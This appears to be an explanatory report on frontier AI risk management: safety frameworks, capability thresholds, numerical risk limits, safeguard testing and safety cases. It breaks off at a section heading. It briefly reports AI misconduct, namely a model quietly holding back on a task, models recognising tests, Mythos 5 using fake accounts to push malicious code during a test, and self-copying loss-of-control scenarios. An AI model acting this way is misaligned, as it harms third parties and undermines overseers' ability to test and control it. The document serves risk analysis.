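# How AI developers manage risk and decide on dangerous launches

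## What a launch decision is and why it can be dangerous

A launch decision is a company's decision to put an AI model into use, whether by its own staff, chosen customers or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, make the decisions with the highest stakes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known, and Z.AI is one of several in China. The group is small because the work is expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred independent experts. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, puts its main duties on a similarly small group. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these are developers that use extraordinary amounts of computing power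 and take in more than $500 million a year.

A frontier developer doesn't fully understand the model it has built. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably as models grow, and tests before launch don't reliably predict what a model will do after release. Anthropic, in a text for the UK's AI safety summit, compared the situation to a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous ability, such as a rocket boost. The abilities that make AI models dangerous also make them useful. A system that could help with a biological weapon could probably help with medical research too, so refusing to launch means giving up benefits.

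The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) addressed the risk that a model could directly cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have occurred without it. The company now uses "catastrophic risk" for larger harms, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

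### Where a company can stop

A company can hold a model back at several points, the earliest of which is during training. Anthropic's 2023 policy separates the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely possessing it. Before any customer uses the model, it might escape the company's control, or a thief might steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Many companies therefore set separate conditions for halting development and for halting deployment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve company policies and for halting deployment in nine.

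The next stage is internal use, when the company's own staff use the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most advanced systems often reach this stage first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. Internal use can be dangerous because a model inside an AI company may have access to the code and data that shape its successor, and to the evidence that staff use to judge whether that successor is safe. Anthropic's current policy identifies major AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for serious sabotage by an AI system. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of this danger with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

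A company can give access to a limited group, or widen access in steps. If Naver, a South Korean developer, identifies a risk in a system, it may under its framework open the system only to authorised users or withhold it until it has added safeguards, depending on the use.

Public release lets anyone use the model, usually through a website or an interface that sends requests to the company's servers. Safeguards will sometimes fail, since users can get some harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. But because the company still holds the weights, it can filter requests, look for patterns of abuse, ban users, or withdraw the model.

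*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. Anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and share the altered version. The developer can't see this happening, and if it finds a flaw, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it. Tse and colleagues also present the case for openness. Outside researchers can examine an open model directly, and hospitals or firms can run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data elsewhere. They add that the largest open models take substantial computing power and skill to run and modify, which for now concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors.

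### Four ways a launch could lead to catastrophe

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and the fear is that a model will supply that expertise to people who lack it. For example, a model could explain each laboratory procedure to a would-be terrorist with an undergraduate science degree and work out why the last attempt failed. Anthropic sets one of its capability thresholds (the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards) at about this level of help. In 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help of this kind, and launched them with extra safeguards. It is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials still protects the public.

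**Cyberattacks.** A criminal group could have an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) find a flaw in the software that runs a city's water supply and write code to exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, and the report does not settle whether attackers or defenders gain more.

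**Loss of control.** The danger here comes from the AI system itself, operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An agent might copy its weights to rented servers, earn the money to pay for them, and keep copying itself while people tried to shut it down. METR has worried about this since 2023, and thought that a system with even a few human helpers might be impractical to stop. The international report judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that the systems of the time were not capable enough to do this. It also found that models were more often telling tests apart from real use, which makes tests a less reliable way to find out what a model can do.

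**AI that speeds up AI research.** Faster research brings the other dangers forward and leaves less time to prepare for them, though it harms nobody directly. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains much of a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Doubling the rate fits two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally amount to a ninefold increase in effective scale each year, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold increase. A safeguard that engineers had planned to finish in two years would then be a year late.

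METR found that company policies most often covered the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer policies covered loss of control, and those that did used various names for it. Meta's framework, for instance, covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

### The risk management cycle

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long had a routine for managing dangers of this sort. Ziosi and colleagues describe how it applies to AI, following the international standards. A company must first set the scope of the exercise and the criteria for an acceptable risk, because a company that picks its limit after seeing the results can always choose one that it meets.

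The company then identifies what could go wrong, such as a novice using the model to make a pathogen. It analyses the risk by estimating how likely the event is and how much harm it would cause. To do this, it may compare the model's answers with those of expert biologists, or run a trial in which only some novices have the model's help. It then evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with the criteria and deciding whether the risk is acceptable. (AI companies also call the tests themselves "evaluations", although the tests are part of analysis.) If the risk is too high, the company reduces it, perhaps by adding a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology.

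The company then has to measure the risk again with the filter in place, since a safeguard may work less well than its designers hoped. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company can add more safeguards or call off the launch. The review continues after launch, because users find new attacks and the world changes, and a company may have to withdraw a model it once judged safe. This post-launch stage mostly fails for models released with open weights. Tse and colleagues note that many standard procedures assume a developer can still restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release. They argue for more cautious limits before an open release because none of those remedies will be available afterwards.

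### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

People who argue about a launch often mean different quantities by "risk." An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these quantities can be.

Suppose a company's model, if launched without safeguards, would have a 10 in 100,000 chance of being used in a catastrophic attack over the next year. Before launch, the company adds filters and monitoring, which lower the chance to 4 in 100,000. The risk that remains after safeguards is called the residual risk. Here it is also the launched model's absolute risk, meaning the total risk the model poses regardless of what other developers do.

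Now suppose that some of those attackers didn't need this model. A quarter of them, who account for 1 of the 4 in 100,000, could have managed with textbooks and search engines. Another half, who account for 2 more, could have managed with a rival's model that is already on the market. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists, so its size depends on what one counts as already existing. This model adds 3 in 100,000 compared with a world without advanced AI, but 1 in 100,000 compared with a world that contains the rival's model.

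| Quantity | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Absolute risk with no safeguards | 10 in 100,000 |
| Residual risk, and absolute risk as launched | 4 in 100,000 |
| Marginal risk, compared with a world without advanced AI | 3 in 100,000 |
| Marginal risk, compared with a world that has the rival's model | 1 in 100,000 |

There are decent reasons to use marginal risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it generally sensible and easier to measure than absolute risk, since catastrophes are too rare to yield good absolute figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cautions that a company should express the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

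*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use to measure the risk a new model adds. If every company compares its model with the riskiest one already available, each launch becomes part of the baseline for the next. Five companies in turn could each add 1 in 100,000 to the risk and truthfully call their own contribution small, while the total rose by 5 in 100,000.

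### How safety frameworks arose

The idea of writing the rules for such decisions in advance came from METR, then called ARC Evals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that each developer specify how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up. METR hoped the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry, because development would stop only if testing found dangerous abilities, and only until protections caught up. METR didn't expect voluntary commitments to be enough by themselves.

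Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19, 2023. It borrowed the idea of safety levels, each with stricter protections than the last, from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It also committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models advanced beyond its ability to protect them. According to Anthropic's review of its own policy (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks.

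By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations that October because they included Shanghai AI Lab. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, some signatories were still missing, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI).

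*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) found that the early frameworks generally did not build on the risk management literature, and that they lacked a well-defined limit on acceptable risk. Companies have since written fuller versions, partly because laws in California and the European Union now call for them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority.

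Even a strict framework binds only the company that adopts it. Developers delayed launches and paused training in 2026, but METR had warned at the outset that cautious companies might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. If a company holds back a dangerous model, a less careful competitor may launch first and do more harm. But launching first may itself be very dangerous, so when, if ever, does it leave the world safer?

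## How developers decide how much risk is acceptable

Even a company that worries about a less careful rival has to decide how much danger it will accept from its own model. Most developers decide this indirectly, by picking an ability that would make a model dangerous, treating it as a capability threshold, and specifying what protection a model with that ability needs. They use abilities because staff can test for them, while nobody can observe the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

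### From a threat to a threshold

Developers first have to choose which threats need a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions: the AI's ability could plausibly lead to harm, the harm would be severe, the company can measure the ability, the outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, the same scale as Anthropic's first policy. On this basis, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

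The condition about measurement is odd, because an ability is no less dangerous when nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI has a lower tier for several abilities that fall short of its conditions, including a model's capacity to copy itself and resist shutdown. It studies these abilities but attaches only "potential" responses to them.

Developers turn a threat into a threshold by asking what stops people from carrying it out today. For example, a would-be terrorist with an undergraduate science degree has to obtain a known pathogen, grow it and spread it. The obstacle at each stage is sometimes money or materials, but often it is practical know-how, because the published instructions don't explain why an experiment failed. A model removes that obstacle if it can work out the mistake from a description of the failure, rather than only recite textbooks. The threshold therefore belongs at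 the point where a model can give non-experts expert help with troubleshooting.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold near this point. OpenAI's applies when a model gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's applies when a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons and use them.

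The path to harm also determines the safeguards. In this example, the attackers are customers with modest skills, and there may be many of them. The main worry is that a reliable jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, will spread. Anthropic uses classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies), exemptions for vetted researchers, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security against opportunistic thieves. In 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard for this threshold, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger from many users with a working jailbreak.

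The same reasoning leads to different safeguards when the attacker is different. Anthropic has another biological threshold for models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The attacker here is a well-funded team that might steal the model's weights, so Anthropic recommends that developers reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand most routine operations by leading state hackers. However, Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as those it uses against novices, applied to more kinds of request.

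### How the thresholds compare

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table compares the levels in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* with OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

| Developer and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Helps a novice create a known threat | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Equals giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant |
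| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of one unaided | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unaided, or devises new kinds of attack | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Substantially speeds up AI progress; at a higher level, automates any of the company's AI research teams |
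| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic training; at a higher level, replaces rare specialists | No separate threshold | Replaces all research staff, or doubles the pace of progress |

The frameworks cover different risks and set different thresholds. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks but has one for misaligned systems (AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend) that companies or governments rely on heavily. Google DeepMind has a level for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list in 2025. A company whose AI tools tripled its rate of progress would pass Anthropic's threshold for automated research but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level.

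A model that reaches the High level in OpenAI's framework needs safeguards before outside release, and its weights need stronger security during development. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release the model. OpenAI hasn't specified the Critical safeguards in the framework, and it commits to halting development until it has.

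That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI found signs that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was writing a new one. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI gave a model the Critical rating for the first time, still under the existing framework. OpenAI therefore had to work out what the Critical level required when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet those requirements.

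The High level is vaguely worded too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the biological threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or one that enables all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. The critique also objects that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without saying how sure it must be that they do.

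### Why Anthropic stopped listing controls

Anthropic's early policies listed protections for each AI Safety Level, and a model that required a given level needed every protection on its list. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models. In version 3.4 of its policy, it instead recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained. That version took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on December 2.

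Anthropic's own experience supports the change. In 2023 it decided that a model able to copy itself and survive without human help would need third-level protections. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had described didn't require those protections, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It also found that some of its prescribed testing methods could become outdated as research advanced.

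Under the new approach, a developer whose model could help novices make biological weapons should argue that neither using its products nor stealing the model's weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This argument and the evidence for it are called a safety case. The developer can choose any safeguards that make the argument succeed.

Somebody has to judge whether an argument is strong, which is harder than spotting a missing control. Two competent people can disagree about whether a risk has risen "significantly". Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It recommends the strong-argument standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it regardless of what others do, and its unconditional plans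 are more modest.

### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. From March 2025, the lower of its two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this level, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company liked.

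Later that month Anthropic switched to measuring the pace of progress, and asked whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity. That is a weaker test, because progress also depends on things such as computing power, so doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress itself.

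The July version dealt with a subtler case. Suppose good ideas were running out and progress would have fallen to half its usual speed, but AI tools brought it back to normal. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't meet the threshold, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway process in which better AI produces still faster improvement. That aim is reasonable, but it means AI could take over much of the research, with people following less and less of it, without the threshold being met.

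Even the revised threshold proved hard to apply. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported METR's calculation that the figures in the unredacted report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interpreted METR's wider investigation as showing that they had.

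On November 10 Anthropic announced, in a filing for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. As Zinner explains, by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders have too little of the forecasting evidence to check the judgment.

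Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects developers to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic's repeated rewriting of its threshold partly supports this suspicion, although in November the company declared the threshold met when it could have revised it again. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require Anthropic to stop. At this point, the company plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, and publish its findings for outside review.

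### Limits stated as numbers

Risk tolerance is how much danger a developer will accept once safeguards are in place. It differs from a capability threshold, which marks where danger begins. Other industries state their risk tolerance as numbers.

One of the safety goals the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986 is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Engineers can't design a pump to meet that goal, so the regulator also uses a more practical benchmark, that a reactor should have no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year. At that limit, a country with about 95 reactors would have roughly one damaged core a century.

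Aviation regulators derived their best-known limit from the accident record. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours of flight, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided that rate among them, so each type of failure is allowed a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

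An AI company could do something similar for the biological example. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 people a year would seriously try to make a weapon with the model's help. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 10 in 10,000 chance with an unguarded version. A successful attack kills 50,000 people on average. The unguarded model adds 9 in 10,000 to each person's chance, or 0.018 expected attacks a year across all 20 people. At 50,000 deaths per attack, that is 900 extra expected deaths a year.

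Now suppose the company will accept no more than 10 expected deaths a year from this threat. Safeguards that stop 95% of the dangerous help would leave 45 expected deaths, so the company can't launch. To reach 10, the safeguards must stop about 98.9%. With a numerical limit, engineers can calculate how effective the safeguards must be, which they couldn't do with a word like "significantly".

Expected deaths are an incomplete measure of risk. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, but many people would consider it far worse than 8,000 separate fatal accidents, since nobody would be left to recover. Dutch guidelines for hazardous industrial sites address a smaller version of this problem by requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer. An AI company could likewise set a separate, much stricter limit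 for the worst outcomes.

### Why most developers give no number

Developers mostly describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels", and its current reports rate them as "low" or "very low". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but does not say what probability of that harm is acceptable. xAI's August 2025 framework did contain figures, such as a requirement that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. That requirement limits a test result and does not establish how many deaths it would prevent.

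When developers rate risk in words rather than numbers, changes in the rating are hard to interpret. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. A report carried by the investing platform Webull adds that the company thought its arguments would probably still support the lower rating, but was less certain of them. The same change in rating could describe an increase in risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

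The main objection to numerical risk limits is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often valves and pumps fail, but AI developers have no record of catastrophes to work from. Human attackers also adapt to safeguards, and each new model may behave differently from the last. A precise figure built on guesses could give false confidence, and a company under pressure to launch could adjust the guesses until the figure fell below its limit.

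The nuclear record shows that this worry applies even where the data are good. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, the world has had five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. The American benchmark is one in 10,000. That benchmark never applied to the reactors in Ukraine and Japan, so the comparison is rough, but it is possible only because a regulator wrote down a number instead of a phrase like "very small".

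Uncertain estimates can also be useful. If the example's estimate of 900 deaths could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the safeguards would have to stop somewhere between 89% and 99.9% of the dangerous help. That range is too wide to settle a close case, but it would rule out a launch with safeguards that stop only 80%. A company that launches without an estimate still accepts some level of risk, but doesn't say what it is.

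Anthropic itself judges whether the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and its reports must explain that judgment. The company earns money from a launch, but some of the people who bear the risk, such as the victims of a pandemic, might never have used its products. The nuclear goal for the risk to a plant's neighbours stays the same however much electricity the plant sells. A published number would let people outside the company object to the level of risk before a launch exposed them to it.

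*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a sensible compromise in which companies state how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make launch decisions. This seems workable for biological weapons, since experts can at least argue about how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. It is much harder for loss of control, where the "attacker" is the model and nobody has a good way to estimate how often it would try. In both cases, the risk estimate depends heavily on how well the safeguards work, which developers have to find out by testing them.

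## How developers estimate the risk that remains

In the invented example of 20 would-be attackers, the launch depended on whether the safeguards stopped about 98.9% of the dangerous help. No single test measures that percentage, so staff first measure what the model could do without safeguards, then how much of that the safeguards prevent. An error in either measurement carries into the final estimate.

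### What the model can do

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run, and a developer can put a thousand virology questions to a model in an afternoon. But a high score is only weak evidence that the model can troubleshoot an experiment. Agent tasks are closer to real life. For example, the model might have to break into a simulated network. Uplift trials are closer still, and they compare novices who have the model's help with novices who have only the internet. These trials are slow and expensive, so few people take part and the results have wide margins of error.

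Developers also can't use a test to argue that a dangerous ability is missing once models score near the maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that the company's best task-based tests of AI research had reached this stage. Anthropic also has a test called CoBench, which uses real problems that its staff solved in the past and excludes those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 found the root cause of 50.3% of the problems, and Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release, found 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would reach about 85%. The gap is evidence that the models still lack this ability, although the 85% figure is also a judgement.

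### Abilities the tests miss

A model can score badly because it lacks an ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation by giving the model tools, better instructions and many attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries, and a patient attacker who can recognise the right answer can try that many times.

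Testers also use "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have less safety training, because when a model refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could have done it. Anthropic used one to measure how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

Some refusals are hard to spot. Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved the known methods but held back from inventing new ones. According to Mowshowitz, staff noticed only three days later, when they reviewed the notebook by hand. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same behaviour would have produced a low score, making the model seem less dangerous than it was.

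Nobody can measure how much the testers missed, so a careful developer leaves a margin for error and strengthens its safeguards before tests prove that a model has crossed a threshold.

### The Claude Opus 4 precaution

In a small uplift trial of Claude Opus 4, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for helping novices, as it had been able to do with every earlier model, and that a firm answer would take more study. In May 2025, it therefore launched Opus 4 with the third-level protections that the threshold called for, and launched the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 without them.

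The protections included classifiers aimed at a narrow range of weapons-related requests and limits on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, these limits would slow a thief down and give staff more time to notice. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

The precaution let Anthropic launch without first settling a difficult scientific question. But the company could no longer argue that the model was too weak to help an attacker, so its case for the launch depended on the safeguards.

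### Testing the safeguards

Developers test safeguards by attacking them, which they call red-teaming. If 300 independent attacks all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such attacks would succeed. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 failures in a row. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried. In Mowshowitz's reading of the August report, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied only on its own red team could easily overrate its safeguards.

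The filters also have to be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 missed some of its traffic until April 2026. The unfiltered chats came from roughly 50,000 people whom vendors had hired to give feedback on the models, and the filters skipped them because they were labeled for internal use. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to "low", up from "very low" in February. Its main worry was that there might be other gaps like this one.

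In the invented example, if red-teaming shows that the filters stop 99.5% of the dangerous help, expected deaths fall from 900 a year to 4.5, below the limit of 10. But if 2% of the traffic never reaches the filters, expected deaths rise to about 22, more than twice the limit, even if no attacker knows about the gap and seeks it out.

### The model's own behaviour

To estimate the risk of losing control of a model, the developer has to consider what the model might do without a human attacker. Testers put it in situations where it could cheat, deceive or exceed its instructions. They also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

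Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that turned into a real incident. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

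Chain of thought is good evidence only if training hasn't rewarded the model for disguising it. If rewards depend partly on the written reasoning, a model can learn to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward calculation in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz reports that the company thinks this made Mythos Preview's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic had believed it had removed almost all such exposure, but then found more.

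### A small safety case

A safety case combines these findings into one argument. Suppose a developer wants to show that launching the model with its safeguards will not make novices significantly more likely to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon. The developer might support this top claim with the following claims, which use figures from the invented example.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
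|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model raises a novice's chance of success to at most 10 in 10,000 | Uplift trial; experts' review of the model's advice | Real attackers are more persistent than the volunteers |
| The model did not hide its abilities | Tests of a helpful-only version; review of its chain of thought | The model recognised the tests |
| The filters stop 99.5% of the dangerous help they screen | Red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Someone finds a new jailbreak after launch |
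| The filters screen all the traffic | Audit of every route to the model | The audit misses a route |
| Thieves are unlikely to get the weights | Attempted break-ins by security testers | An insider helps the thieves |

The top claim depends on all five supporting claims. If each had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 77%. If any were false, the developer would have launched with a risk it hadn't properly estimated, though a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily follow.

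The weakest claim here is probably that the filters screen all the traffic. One forgotten route would make it false, and more red-teaming of the filters wouldn't reveal the mistake. The contractor gap lasted eleven months at a company that was watching its filters closely. To strengthen the claim, the developer could send harmless test requests through every route each day and check that the filters catch them.

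### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes arguments of this kind for its models as a group. Under its policy, a Risk Report must explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together. A trial version by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned models as very low but "not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low" too, but higher than for earlier models. The table gives the ratings from Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to July 15.

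| Threat | August rating | A main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low, up from very low | Models may be better at concealment, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes |
| Automated AI research | Low, with less confidence than before | The best task-based tests no longer separate strong models |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Low | The filters may have other gaps |
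| New chemical and biological weapons | Low | Nobody knows how many groups would try, or how often they would succeed |

To assess the risk from misaligned models, Anthropic divides misalignment into types. For each type, the company considers the probability that it exists, the harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. Multiplying the three gives the expected harm. Anthropic mostly describes these quantities in words rather than numbers. For instance, it says its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and widespread misalignment that it hasn't discovered.

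Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason and act against oversight without leaving traces. Months of use without signs of serious sabotage would be good evidence that little had taken place if the models lacked this ability, but much weaker evidence if they had it. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

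Mowshowitz raises a related objection to multiplying the probabilities. Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that it could limit the harm from widespread misalignment it doesn't know about. But its tests and monitoring would already have missed that misalignment, so the company has less reason to expect the same methods to limit the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a 10% chance that monitoring misses the resulting harm. Multiplying them gives a combined chance of 0.1%. If whatever hid the misalignment also hides the harm from monitoring, the combined chance is close to 1%. This is a good objection, and it makes "low" easier to defend than "very low".

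Anthropic attributes the higher rating for misaligned models to incidents in cybersecurity tests. In September it kept the rating for Claude Opus 5.5. It also judged that this model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but couldn't replace the scarce experts needed for new ones.

The August report does contain some numbers on new weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced actor tries to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance of use at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the high figures gives 1 in 500, and multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000. The report's overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, matches the result for ten such actors. Because Anthropic gave the separate figures, Mowshowitz could identify the one he disagreed with. He thinks the estimate for use is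 much too low, especially for accidental release.

### What weakens the evidence

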